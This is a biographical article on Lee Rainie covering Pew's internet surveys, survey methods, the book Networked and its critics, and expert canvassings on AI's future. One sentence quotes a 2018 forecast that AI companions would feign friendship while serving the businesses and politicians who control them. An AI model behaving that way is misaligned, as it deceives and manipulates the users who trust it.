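# Lee Rainie: from the Pew Internet Project to Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center

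## From political reporting to 24 years of internet surveys at Pew

Lee Rainie is an American journalist turned survey researcher. He founded the Pew Internet & American Life Project (the Pew Internet Project) in 1999, ran Pew's research on the internet and technology until 2023, and now directs a center at Elon University in North Carolina that studies what the public and experts think about artificial intelligence. For a quarter of a century, people have relied on his teams' numbers when arguing about how Americans use new technologies, most recently AI, or what Americans fear from them.

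### Newspapers, a Kennedy book and U.S. News

Rainie earned a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard and a master's in political science from LIU Post, on Long Island. He reported on politics for the New York Daily News from 1975 to 1987, according to Elon University's *Lee Rainie*. During those years he also co-wrote *Growing up Kennedy* (Rainie, Quinn and Quigley, 1983), under the name Harrison Rainie. The book follows the third generation of the Kennedy family, including how press intrusion had affected them.

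He moved to the newsweekly U.S. News & World Report in 1987 and stayed for twelve years. Elon lists him as managing editor for all twelve, which is almost certainly wrong. Shepard (1998), in *Into The Fray*, a feature for the American Journalism Review, reported that James Fallows became editor in September 1996, three days after dismissing the magazine's second- and third-ranking editors, Peter W. Bernstein and Christopher Ma. When the feature appeared in the January/February 1998 issue, Rainie was managing editor and Fallows's second-in-command. Rainie therefore most likely got the job between September 1996 and the end of 1997, and held it for at most three years.

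Before that he had covered American politics and edited the sections on national news, science and society, and cultural trends, according to ASA Footnotes (2014), the American Sociological Association's newsletter. He also oversaw the magazine's online presence, according to *Lee Rainie, Director, Pew Internet & American Life Project*, an interview published by the trade site InternetNews after the 2004 election. That was about as close as his career had come to the internet before Pew contacted him.

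### The 1999 grant proposal

Rainie gave the fullest account of the founding in an interview with the journalist Mark Glaser for MediaShift, *Pew Internet Finds Good (and Bad) of Web’s Social Impact* (Glaser, 2007). He said the Pew Charitable Trusts hired him as a consultant in the summer of 1999 to write the grant proposal for a project that he then ran. Most attention at the time was going to the internet's effect on the economy, but Pew already wanted to study its effect on social life, using national telephone surveys and analysis with no advocacy. Rainie said that policy arguments about the internet then had "a sort of theological dimension", in that people believed the technology would do something because their argument required it to. After 25 years in journalism, he thought the offer sounded too good to be true and asked where the trap doors were.

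Under the proposal, the project would study how internet use affected six areas of life: families, communities, health care, education (in and out of school), politics and civic life, and the workplace. Rainie told Glaser in 2007 that this list had hardly changed.

Pew created the project in December 1999 (Rainie, 2003, *Robert Lewis Shayon Lecture*). The Tides Center in San Francisco administered the grant, and Andrew Kohut, who ran Pew's political polling, chaired the board. The early plans went well beyond polling. *A partnership in Internet research*, an old Elon University description of the project, also mentions "classic shoe-leather reporting" and watching what people did online. But the project became known for its surveys.

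### Random samples and invited experts

A nationally representative survey begins with a list, or a way of generating one, that covers nearly the whole population. For American telephone polls, a computer picked phone numbers at random, so nobody could volunteer for the sample. Interviewers asked everyone who answered the same questions. Some groups answer less readily than others, so analysts weight the responses to correct for this. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of those interviewed, each of their answers counts double.

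Random selection also lets the analysts work out how far bad luck in the draw could have thrown off the result. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Weighting widens it. The formula accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. If a question is badly worded, or if people who hang up differ from those who stay on the line in ways relevant to the topic, the error can be much larger than the margin.

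Rainie's career includes many expert canvassings as well as many random-sample surveys. The organizers of a canvassing send a questionnaire to people they consider knowledgeable and publish the replies. No list of all experts exists, so the organizers can't draw a random sample or weight the replies to match a population. If 60% of those who reply expect a bad outcome, that figure describes only the people who replied, so it has no margin of error. But the organizers also get reasons, often at length, from people who may know things that a random sample of adults does not.

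Pew published both expert and public surveys under its own name, sometimes within weeks of each other. In February 2023 it released a report on how much control people will keep over important decisions as AI spreads, based on answers from invited experts. The report was part of a series that Rainie ran with Janna Anderson of Elon University. In April Pew released a report on AI in hiring, based on a survey of the public. A newspaper could introduce either result with "Pew finds," and readers could not tell from the percentages whether experts or the public had answered.

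### Too late for Napster, too early for internet calls

The project relied mainly on tracking surveys, an approach that Rainie said was chosen when the grant was written. A news organization may finish a poll in a few days, but the project's interviewers called people for at least four weeks, and sometimes for eight or ten. During that time, the staff could add or drop questions. To measure change, they later asked a new random sample the same question and checked whether the share of people saying yes had moved by more than the margins of error allowed.

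This left the problem of when to start. Napster, a program that let strangers copy music files from one another's computers, appeared in 1999, a few months before Rainie wrote his proposal, but the proposal did not mention it. Within six months of opening, the project had to treat Napster as a big deal, and its second piece of research looked at who was sharing files and how many songs were involved. In a 2005 interview with the trade publication ClickZ, which Pew Research Center reposted as *An email interview with Lee Rainie*, he said the project had been "a couple of months late".

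The project made the opposite mistake with internet telephony. When it asked people about the technology in 2004, hardly anyone used it or had even heard of it. Rainie thought the survey came at least a year too early. By 2007 his staff were asking again and finding users.

Surveying a new activity too early or too late limits what researchers can learn about it. If 1% of adults do something, a survey of 1,500 will find about 15 of them, far too few to describe by age or income. If researchers wait until 20% do it, they will have about 300 people to compare, but no later survey can recover the early period. Rainie met the second problem when the project tried to find out whether computers and the internet had made people multitask more. His staff looked for good figures from before the internet and found none, so they could measure multitasking in 2005 but could not tell whether the internet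 had changed it.

Rainie did not get better at anticipating new subjects. His 2002 proposal did not contain the word "blog", and his 2005 proposal had neither "social networking" nor "MySpace". Each became one of the project's main subjects within a year or two. He told Glaser that he expected to keep missing such developments. The project could still study them because it was free to change its questions after Pew had approved the money.

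### Some early numbers

When Rainie spoke to InternetNews after the 2004 election, 37% of American adults did not use the internet, and half of those said they never would. Adoption had stalled in the fall of 2001 and had only just begun to rise slowly again. A fifth of the non-users lived in a home that was online, and some of them had a relative send and read their email for them, so the line between users and non-users was blurry. Rainie suggested that adoption might level off at around 70% over the next five to ten years, as cable television had, but within ten years Pew's own surveys showed it above 80%. The 2004 survey measured internet use at the time well, but non-users' statements that they would never go online were a much poorer guide to later adoption, as was Rainie's forecast.

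Glaser wrote that 39% of Americans had read a blog by January 2006 and that 12% had downloaded a podcast by August, but Pew had published both figures as shares of internet users. More than a quarter of adults were still offline, so 39% of internet users was a little over a quarter of all adults. The podcast figure also included anyone who had ever downloaded one. Only about 1.4 million people, less than 1% of the population, did so regularly, a number Glaser considered a useful reality check for podcasting's boosters.

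### From the telephone to an online panel

In 2004 the Pew Charitable Trusts gathered its polling and research projects, including the Pew Internet Project, into a new organization in Washington, the Pew Research Center. Rainie still had only six colleagues on the project in 2005, by his count. Amanda Lenhart, who had helped found the team and stayed for about 16 years, led much of its work on teenagers. Susannah Fox led its work on health, including how patients look up information and trade stories online. She later became chief technology officer of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

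Meanwhile, the response rate for Pew's telephone surveys fell from more than a third of households in the late 1990s to about 6% by 2018. Pew responded to the decline by setting up the American Trends Panel in 2014, a standing group of adults who agree to take repeated surveys online. People cannot sign themselves up. Pew first recruited members at the end of a random telephone survey, and since 2018 it has mostly recruited them by writing to random home addresses. It lends a tablet and an internet connection to people who have no internet access so that the panel includes them, which is especially important for studying internet use.

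The change made the trend lines somewhat less reliable. People answer questions a little differently on a screen than they do when speaking to an interviewer, and they tend to be franker about anything embarrassing, so part of any difference between the last telephone survey and the first online one may come from the method. For its basic counts of who uses which social media site, Pew kept telephoning until 2021. In 2023 it switched to a survey that people fill in on the web or on paper, and it now marks the break on its charts with a vertical line. A small rise or fall across that line is weak evidence of a real change in use.

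Rainie used the panel for one of his last big surveys, an April 2023 report on AI in hiring. According to the summary on Pew Research Center's *Lee Rainie* publications page, 62% of Americans thought AI would have a major impact on jobholders over the next 20 years. Far fewer expected a major effect on themselves. Majorities opposed letting AI make the final decision to hire or fire someone. Pew surveyed 11,004 adults. The formula above gives a margin of error of 0.9 points for a sample that size, and weighting raised it to 1.4.

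More importantly, Pew ran that survey in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of the people answering had never used a chatbot. In the same survey, 38% of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. When Pew repeated that question, the figure was 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. The 62% figure predates that increase, so quoting it as what Americans think today would be misleading.

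Rainie retired from Pew in 2023, after 24 years. His last report there, published that June, was a canvassing of experts about digital life in 2035.

### An award, and a count that keeps growing

A section of the American Sociological Association gave Rainie its prize for public sociology in 2011 (American Sociological Association's *The Section on Communication, Information Technologies, and Media Sociology’s Public Sociology Award*). In August 2014, at the annual meeting in San Francisco, the association as a whole gave Rainie and the project its award for Excellence in the Reporting of Social Issues. That award is for bringing sociological research to the general public, so it is little evidence of the quality of the project's survey samples.

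Biographies report that the association, in giving him the second award, called his work the "most authoritative source of reliable data" about how people use the internet and how it affects their lives. The profile in ASA Footnotes used slightly more cautious wording, describing the work as "widely regarded as" that source. Burnes Center for Social Change's *Lee Rainie* credits the phrase to the public sociology prize, apparently confusing the two awards.

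The same biographies disagree about how many reports he oversaw, mostly because the project kept publishing and people kept copying old biographies. The project had issued more than 100 reports by 2005 and over 450 by late 2014. After that, the usual figures are 650, 800 and 850. The 800 comes from Pew Research Center's *Lee Rainie*, the biography Pew posted after he left, and the 850 comes from Elon. The 650 must be left over from an earlier year, but it still appears in *Lee Rainie*, a profile on a data nonprofit's site that already lists him at Elon. Each figure is given as "more than", so none is strictly false.

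### What the project could not say

Rainie described the Pew Internet Project to Glaser as "forbidden from advocating anything". His staff could collect data and build arguments from it, but they could not say how the world ought to be. He admitted that this made success hard to judge, because an organization without a cause cannot point to a law it got passed. So the staff looked to press coverage, blog posts, website visits and mentions in congressional testimony as signs that people were using the numbers.

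The rule seems to have helped Rainie and his colleagues gain access to policymakers. By 2014, ASA Footnotes reported, they had testified before Congress on privacy and family issues and had briefed White House officials, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, among many others. A group that campaigned for stricter privacy law would probably not have gotten the same hearing from everyone with a stake in it. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, told Glaser that at its best the project was "the antidote to the echo chamber effect". The award citation in Footnotes and the praise from Rosen, an admirer, are evidence that influential people found the numbers useful, but neither measured whether the wider public trusted Pew more because it took no side.

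The limits of Pew's neutrality are easiest to see in the hiring survey. Pew could report that most Americans did not want AI to make the final decision on firing someone, but it could not say whether they were right or whether a legislature should act on it. When asked whether the internet was good or bad on balance, Rainie regularly answered "it depends", on the person and the circumstances. That is a reasonable reading of the survey data. It is also very convenient for an organization that is not allowed to give any other answer, and an outsider can't tell how much of it came from the data.

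The project stayed out of advocacy, but its choices were not neutral because they depended on judgments about what matters. The funder had decided before the first interview to put families and communities ahead of prices and profits. The project made a similar judgment each time it decided that a new technology had become important enough to ask about.

The canvassings gave Pew a partial way around the rule. For a report that Pew published in February 2022, Rainie and Anderson asked experts to "imagine a better world online", and the experts' hopes included stronger protection of individual rights. Pew could publish that hope as the experts' view, though its staff could not have stated it as their own.

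## Networked: the book with Barry Wellman

Pew let Rainie argue about how the world is, but not about how it ought to be. In 2012 he and Barry Wellman, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, published *Networked*, a book that argued against the "folks who keep moaning that the internet is killing society" (Rainie and Wellman, 2012). They argued that Americans and Canadians had not become isolated, but had come to depend less on a few close-knit groups, such as the family or the village, and more on loose personal networks that each person had to build and maintain. They called this networked individualism.

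The idea came from Wellman. He had studied personal networks since the late 1960s, when he worked on a survey of East York, then a borough of Toronto. Decades before anyone there had the internet at home, most of the people East Yorkers felt closest to lived outside the neighborhood. He later founded the International Network for Social Network Analysis, a society for researchers in the field, and ran a research group called NetLab.

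Rainie contributed Pew's national surveys to the book, and NetLab contributed ethnographic research (close study of how people live), as the Stanford Social Innovation Review noted in a favorable review. Rainie and Wellman had already worked together on a 2006 Pew report about the internet and personal ties. They wrote the book mostly by email and phone, and NetLab members co-wrote five of its eleven chapters.

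### The triple revolution

Rainie and Wellman attribute the change to a "triple revolution". They begin with the Social Network Revolution, a change older than Facebook in how people relate to one another, which cars, cheap flights and direct-dial telephones made easier. Someone who can drive across town to see a friend depends less on their neighbors. The share of American households without a car fell from 21% in 1969 to 8% in 2001. The average American boarded a plane once every four years in 1954, but about two and a half times a year by the mid-2000s.

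The Internet Revolution moved the point of contact from the household to the person, because an email reaches one person rather than whoever picks up the family telephone. The internet also let people look things up without asking a local expert, and publish without asking an editor. The Mobile Revolution then let people keep these connections when they left the house or office.

The order matters to the argument. If close-knit groups were already loosening in the 1950s and 1960s, the internet can't have started the process, though it may have sped it up. (Cars and jets are technologies too, so this does not clear technology in general.)

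### Peter and Trudy

The book opens with an accident early on December 3, 2007, when Trudy Johnson-Lenz tripped on her front steps in Portland, Oregon, and hit her head on a rock. Surgeons removed a third of her skull to give her brain room to swell. They told her husband, Peter, that half of patients in her condition die. Around midnight he emailed some friends a description and a few photos. The friends forwarded the message, and within 36 hours nearly 150 people across North America had written back.

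The people who helped divided the work among themselves, though they often did not know each other. Local friends ran errands and made the house safe for Trudy's return. The director of a transplant bank introduced the couple to a hospital social worker, who coached Peter on insurance and bills. A friend named Lisa Kimball wrote the appeal for money that the couple could not bring themselves to write, and another friend put it on her blog. By the autumn of 2008 about ninety people had given money, including some whom Peter and Trudy had never met. More than thirty provided meals, many of them from far away, by ordering from a local deli through a website. When Peter later had a mild stroke, a friend's wife whom he had never met in person persuaded him to get help.

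The couple counted only about twenty close friends and family among their helpers. Rainie and Wellman see this as the difference between a network and a village, where the people who bring food also know the people who give medical advice. Peter and Trudy's helpers in these different roles mostly did not know each other, so the couple had to keep the mailing lists, choose the scheduling tools, thank the donors and decide how much bad news to send out.

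They were unusually well prepared for this, having built online communities since the 1970s and coined the word "groupware" in 1978 for software that lets people work together. Rainie and Wellman raise the objection that such people are atypical, and reply that their research shows many people networking in similar ways. The story illustrates well how such a network operates, but it can't show how many people have one.

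### Family, work and information

The rest of the book describes the same pattern at home and at work. Family members each have their own phone, calendar and address book, and use the home as a base for dealing with the outside world. At work, people move among several teams and answer less to a single boss. They also finish office tasks at home and do their shopping and family emails at the office.

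Rainie and Wellman argue that people with a search engine need their friends more, because they face more information than they can judge and so go back and forth between searching and asking someone they trust.

This takes skill. People have to remember who can help with what, keep up ties that would otherwise lapse, and earn trust by helping others. They gain freedom, but many no longer have one community that will look after them without being asked. They also give up privacy to their acquaintances and to the companies that analyze what they post. Peter and Trudy found that the internet made it easier to start relationships but harder to sustain them.

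### Did Americans lose their confidants?

The best-known evidence against the book's view came from the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of American adults. In 1985 and 2004, interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the previous six months. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the average number of names had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody had risen from 10.0% to 24.6%. About 1,500 people answered each time, so sampling error can't explain a change that big. Either Americans had lost confidants or something had gone wrong with the measurement.

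McPherson and colleagues were themselves "cautious (perhaps even skeptical)" about the size of the change, and they did not attribute it mainly to technology. They suggested that people might have begun to interpret "important matters" as terrorism and war, or might not have counted emails and phone calls as discussion. The explanation that interested them most was that longer working hours and commutes had left families less time for close friends, while phones and the internet helped them maintain a wider set of weaker ties.

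Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, thought the result was too big to be true. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, he concluded that it was almost surely an artifact of the survey rather than a real change in people's lives. Some of the details do look odd. The share of married people with no confidant went from 6.6% to 22.2%, although most presumably talk to their spouses. Of those who belonged to four or more organizations, 14.9% named nobody, according to a summary of Fischer's case on The Society Pages, a sociology site. A correction in 2008, after the survey's operator found 41 miscoded responses, still showed the share with no confidant rising from 8% in 1985 to 23% in 2004.

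McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009) replied in *Models and marginals* that any plausible model of the data showed a clear decline. They also pointed out that some of the oddities Fischer had found involved very few people, as the American Sociological Association reported in *Sociologists debate* (2009). The share of people with postgraduate degrees who named nobody had jumped from 1% to 16%, a shift of just 22 cases. They agreed with Fischer that the 2004 data overstated isolation, but disagreed that nothing had changed.

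Pew responded with a new survey, led by Keith Hampton, and published the results as *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009). Hampton was a former doctoral student of Wellman's and Rainie was a coauthor, so the team was not neutral. They found that 12% of Americans had nobody with whom they discussed important matters, far below the quarter reported in 2006. When they also counted anyone the respondent considered "especially significant", only 6% had nobody. But Hampton and his colleagues confirmed the other half of the 2006 result, that the average discussion network had shrunk by about a third, or roughly one person, since 1985 and contained fewer people from outside the family.

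They then asked whether technology was to blame, comparing users with non-users of similar age, education and other characteristics. Cell phone owners had discussion networks 12% larger, equivalent to about one extra confidant for every four people who have two each. The difference is small, but it counts against the theory that phones isolate people. However, users of sites such as Facebook and MySpace were 30% less likely to know at least some of their neighbors.

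Later research has mostly supported Fischer on the 2004 figures. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that the number of names people gave depended heavily on who interviewed them, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis (2013), *Buddy system*. Each name led to more questions, which gave hurried interviewers a reason not to press for names. Lee and Bearman argued in 2017 that in 2004, an election year, people took "important matters" to mean politics, which is close to the first explanation McPherson and colleagues offered and then played down. The claim that isolation nearly tripled now looks very weak, but the smaller decline that Pew found in its own survey is harder to dismiss.

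None of these studies measured loneliness, and a person with three confidants can still be lonely. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, 16% of Americans said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time, and another 38% said they sometimes did. We can't tell from a single survey whether the internet has made people more or less lonely.

### Friends first met online

Newer figures relate to another part of the argument, whether the internet brings people relationships they would not otherwise have had. Sidoti and McClain (2026), in *Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship Online*, reported in November that 24% of American adults have at least one friend they first met online. The share is 43% among people under 30, 8% among those 65 and over, and 45% among LGBTQ adults, which is about double the share among other adults. Most people with such friends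 have also met them in person.

That fits Rainie and Wellman's view rather well. They expected people to use the internet to find others like themselves when few lived nearby, and they never saw online life as separate from the rest of life. Still, three-quarters of adults have no friend they met online, and the figures do not show whether online friends added to other friends or replaced them. Online ties can also be easy to drop. In October, McClain, Gottfried, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Online Community and Connection in America*, found that nearly four in ten adults belong to an online community and that about a third have left one.

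### What the reviewers saw

Saul Greenberg, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, wished he had read *Networked* sooner. His team had built a program called Community Bar to help a small, close group keep in touch, and tried it in their own laboratory. It fitted badly because the laboratory contained several overlapping circles whose members wanted different amounts of contact, and because the program was of little use to anyone who was often away from a desk. Greenberg thought the triple revolution would have given his team better assumptions to start from. His account is good evidence that the idea is useful to designers, though he was explaining a failure after the fact, which is easier than predicting one.

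The most damaging criticism concerns cause and effect. Miconi (2013), in the International Journal of Communication, observed that sociable people may be the ones who take up sociable technology. The online activities in Hampton's analysis included blogging, sharing photos and instant messaging, but not watching videos alone. The included activities all involve other people, so it is hardly surprising that those who did them had more friends. Hampton and colleagues controlled for education and age, but not for how outgoing someone already was, and they said plainly that their results did not show cause. Rainie and Wellman nevertheless wrote that networks are large and diverse "thanks to the way people use technology", a causal claim that the survey does not support.

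Miconi also thought Rainie and Wellman had left out conflict and social class. If well-connected people gain most from the internet, it may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Rainie and Wellman concede that some people use their networks better than others, but the case they chose makes the problem look worse than they admit. Peter and Trudy were self-employed, with no disability plan or group health insurance. Donations from some ninety people made up part of the difference, but the couple were still hit hard financially. Someone in the same position with few connections would not have had those donations.

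Other reviewers objected to the book's cheerfulness. In *Networks Need a Deeper Read*, an essay for the magazine Convivium, Milton Friesen complained that Rainie and Wellman caricatured their critics as people who think the sky is falling. He has a point, since they use almost those words, but they also say that the changes are both good and bad, and they warn about surveillance. His complaint that they treat individualism as a sound basis for society without arguing for it is harder to answer. They come closest when they say that networked people still rely on one another, but this describes how such a society works without showing that it is better.

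Jenny Davis, then a doctoral candidate in sociology, was more sympathetic. In a review for Cyborgology, a blog on The Society Pages, she praised the term networked individualism because it avoids a choice between the group and the lone individual. But she questioned how Rainie and Wellman interpreted some awkward facts. They reported that 13% of American cell phone owners had pretended to be on the phone to avoid talking to someone, and soon afterward concluded that mobile phones "both liberate and reassure". Davis thought this was one possible interpretation and wanted to see others. She acknowledged that they were arguing against pessimists, which explains the slant.

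The psychiatrist Jacqueline Olds, writing in American Scientist (2012), called the book excellent and agreed that illness had become less lonely now that patients could compare notes. But she was not convinced that all was well. She wrote that friends had fewer books and shows in common to talk about, guests would not commit to a dinner two weeks away, and people sitting together were half waiting for the next message. Rainie and Wellman barely address these concerns because they mostly count ties and contacts. Hampton and colleagues found that people saw each of their closest contacts in person on about 210 days a year, but an evening together spent looking at a phone would count as one of those days.

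### From three revolutions to four

According to Elon University's *White House Chronicle features Lee Rainie on AI and the future of work*, Rainie gave a different list of revolutions on the PBS program in 2024: broadband, mobile connectivity, social media and AI. AI was the fourth, he said, "and I would argue the biggest". He dated the first AI programs to about 72 years earlier and said AI had come into very wide use only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

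Besides adding AI, the new list replaces the book's Social Network Revolution with social media. The Social Network Revolution came first in the book and was a change in how people relate to one another, while social media comes third on the new list. Mobile is on both lists, and broadband roughly takes the place of the internet. Every item on the new list is a digital technology, so the list leaves out the book's best reply to the pessimists, that close-knit groups were loosening before the internet arrived. Anyone who treats the two lists as the same will misunderstand the book, though it would be unfair to infer a change of theory from a few sentences on television.

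His ranking of AI was a personal judgment, not a survey finding, and the evidence in *Networked* is little help in assessing it. Rainie and Wellman could argue that heavy users of email, texts and Facebook were being sociable because these tools mostly connect people with other people. A person talking to a chatbot may not be in touch with anyone. By 2026, most Americans expected AI to weaken human bonds.

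## Asking experts about the future with Janna Anderson

*Networked* drew on surveys of how people already lived, but Rainie also asked experts what might come next. Between 2004 and June 2023, he and Janna Anderson, a journalism professor at Elon University, ran 16 canvassings of people who built, studied or worried about digital technology. Anderson had worked as a journalist for 20 years before joining Elon in 1999, and Pew paid her as a contract researcher for most of the canvassing period, according to Elon University's *Janna Anderson*. The university credits her as lead writer of all the joint reports, though Pew listed other authors first on several.

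### Predictions about the telephone

Rainie's partnership with Anderson began with his plan to study predictions about the internet made from 1990 to 1995, when the web and the first browsers appeared. He wanted to do what the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Pool and his students went through official documents, technical publications, speeches and advertising from around 1900 to establish what experts then thought the telephone would do to American life, so that readers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

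Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* dates Rainie's suggestion to a visit in 2000, when he spoke to Anderson and her colleague Connie Book. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* says he approached Elon officials in mid-2001. Both may be right if he raised the idea in conversation and came back later with a proposal. He and Anderson were already in touch by 2000, because Pew helped pay for a project in which her students recorded a week of internet use by 24 local families.

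Book made the first attempt. With 12 undergraduates and money from Pew, she searched a large archive of news articles for predictions published between 1993 and 1995. Their 2002 paper sorted several hundred of them into themes, such as that the internet would transform schools or create new privacy problems. (Book later became Elon's president.)

In 2003 Pew provided more than $30,000 for Anderson to search more widely. Sixty-five students in a media history class helped her find and log predictions, and she then spent six months checking the entries. The database holds more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people. None came from Book's study, because Anderson used a more detailed method of searching and sorting.

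The main advantage of Pool's method is that nobody in the database could have adjusted a forecast to fit later events. But the database can't show how many experts agreed about anything, because the experts were not all answering the same question.

### The first canvassing

According to Elon University, a suggestion from the futurist and novelist Bruce Sterling led Rainie to fund a survey of experts. The reasoning, as Pew Research Center (2006) later explained it, was that people who had been so thoughtful about the internet in the early 1990s might be just as insightful about the next decade.

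In September 2004 the Pew Internet Project emailed invitations to a 24-question online survey to people from the database and to other technology experts and social analysts. It asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues and friends. By November 1, 1,286 people had replied. About half had been online before 1993, roughly a third worked at academic institutions, and another third for companies or consulting firms. Nobody can calculate a response rate because, with the forwarding, the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown.

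Respondents read statements about the coming decade and could agree, disagree or "challenge" each one, then explain their answer in writing, signed or anonymously. The organizers tried to roughly balance good, bad and neutral outcomes, and wrote the statements to provoke reactions rather than to express their own beliefs. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reported the results. Cambria Press later turned the first five canvassings into books, from *Up for Grabs* to *Battle for Control*.

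### Bigger networks and more trust

One of the 2004 statements, on the subject of *Networked*, predicted that by 2014 internet use would make people's social networks far larger than they had traditionally been. This would "enhance trust in society", according to the statement, because people would have more sources for checking information about jobs, services and products. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* reports that 39% agreed, 20% disagreed, 27% challenged the statement and 15% did not respond.

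It is unclear what the 39% agreed with. Peter Shane, a law professor, thought the first sentence "clearly true" but wrote that the second did not follow. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel expected larger networks made up mostly of "low-value, low-trust relationships". Someone with either view could reasonably have agreed because of the first sentence, disagreed because of the second, or challenged the whole statement. Barry Wellman, Rainie's future coauthor, wrote at some length about the growth of networks but did not mention trust in his published answer.

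So the 39% doesn't show what share expected bigger networks or what share expected more trust. Two separate statements would have given both numbers. The organizers acknowledged the problem in their first report and said the written answers were the survey's most interesting product. For this survey statement, the written answers were more useful than the percentages.

### Would AI take more jobs than it created?

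By the sixth canvassing, in the winter of 2013–14, the organizers were asking about AI. Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports 1,896 people's answers on whether AI and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of these people, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

The optimists argued mainly from history. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's designers, said that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone would have to make and service the new devices. Others thought the deadline was too soon. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, did not expect autonomous devices to be truly autonomous within 12 years. On the other side, Tom Standage of The Economist argued that earlier technological revolutions had happened more slowly, so people had longer to retrain. John Markoff, a New York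 Times reporter, complained that the questionnaire did not let him answer that this was too hard to predict.

The deadline has now passed, and the 52% look closer to the truth. The United States had nearly 20 million more jobs at the end of 2025 than in August 2014, when Pew published the report, and unemployment had fallen from about 6% to about 4.5%. Some pessimists had feared masses of unemployable people by then, and that did not happen. But these figures don't settle the question, because employers hire for many reasons, including population growth, and nobody can count all the jobs that AI and robots created or removed. The figures also cover only one country.

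More detailed evidence from 2025 is mixed. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since the release of ChatGPT than during earlier waves of new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records and found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other occupations. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so even if the optimists were right about 2025, their forecasts for 2035 could still be wrong.

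Some respondents became gloomier well before the deadline. In 2014 the futurist Amy Webb rejected the idea that technology would permanently displace most workers, and wrote that "the collar of the future is a hoodie". Four years later she told Rainie and Anderson that AI would eventually leave a large number of people permanently out of work. The statements are compatible, but her emphasis had changed.

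### From "better off" to "in control"

Webb's later answer came from a canvassing in the summer of 2018, in which 979 people considered life in 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) offered them two possibilities. AI might leave most people better off than in 2018, most of the time, or it might reduce human autonomy so much that most people would not be better off. Of those who answered, 63% chose the hopeful option and 37% chose the other. Neither option suited someone who expected AI to take people's jobs but not their autonomy.

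Respondents in the 63% could still have concerns about AI. By Elon University's count, 92% of all respondents expressed some, for example about surveillance, weapons or the loss of human skills. The Hill's *Pew study* presented the 63% as a majority of AI experts, although the respondents also included business leaders, policy people and activists. Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, an article for Fortune, reported "not better off" as "worse off", but the 37% also included anyone who expected no change.

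The experts' written answers have proved more accurate than the headlines. Four years before ChatGPT's release, Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, predicted that people would take advice from AI companions on anything from clothes to marriage. She added that the companions would seem to want friendship but would serve the businesses and politicians who controlled them.

In the summer of 2020, 602 people answered whether most organizations' AI systems would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2021) reported in *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* that 68% said no and 32% said yes. Many respondents wrote that companies would prioritize profit and governments would prioritize control, and that competition between the United States and China would matter more than ethics.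 Others pointed out that people do not agree on what ethical AI would be.

The question's wording made it easy to answer "no," because a company could build a careful, fair product and still be working primarily for its shareholders. Marcel Fafchamps, an economist at Stanford, argued that every AI system contains ethical principles whether or not people realize it, since a self-driving car must weigh its passengers' safety against that of people on the road. In his view, it matters whose principles they are, which a yes-or-no question about the public good only partly captures.

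The next canvassing on AI was about human agency, meaning people's ability to make and control the decisions that matter in their lives. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* came out in February 2023 and drew on 540 replies. The question was whether, by 2035, AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes. ChatGPT was widely in the news when Pew published the report, but the respondents had answered in the summer of 2022, months before its release.

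One of them, Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council, posted his answer on his blog as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). He saw at least three questions in one: whether such technology could exist, whether some of it would, and whether most technology would be like that. He expected people to have created such technology by 2035 but doubted that they would be using it. His forecast was pessimistic, but it could count as a yes if "designed to allow" is read literally. Pew also described the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, although hoping for something is different from expecting it.

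Rainie and Anderson improved the design of their last canvassing at Pew by asking separately for the best and the most harmful changes likely by 2035, and then asking how respondents felt about the future they foresaw. Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*, published in June 2023, drew on 305 replies from the two months after Christmas 2022. Of the respondents, 42% felt equally excited and concerned, 37% more concerned and 18% more excited. They expected great benefits in health care, science and education, but many were deeply worried about people's well-being.

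That 37% is almost the same as the 38% of American adults who were more concerned than excited in Pew's December 2022 survey. But the adults were answering about AI in daily life and the experts about digital technology in 2035, so the similar figures don't show that the two groups agreed.

Most respondents were hopeful in 2018, and most were doubtful in 2020 and 2022. Experts may well have become more pessimistic, but these numbers can't show it because the questions and many of the respondents changed each time.

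### Looking back from 2020

Four of the early canvassings asked about life in 2020. At the end of that year, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) compared the forecasts on eight topics with later developments and interviewed some of the original respondents for *Predicting the Internet*. They concluded that many of the forecasts had been "on the mark".

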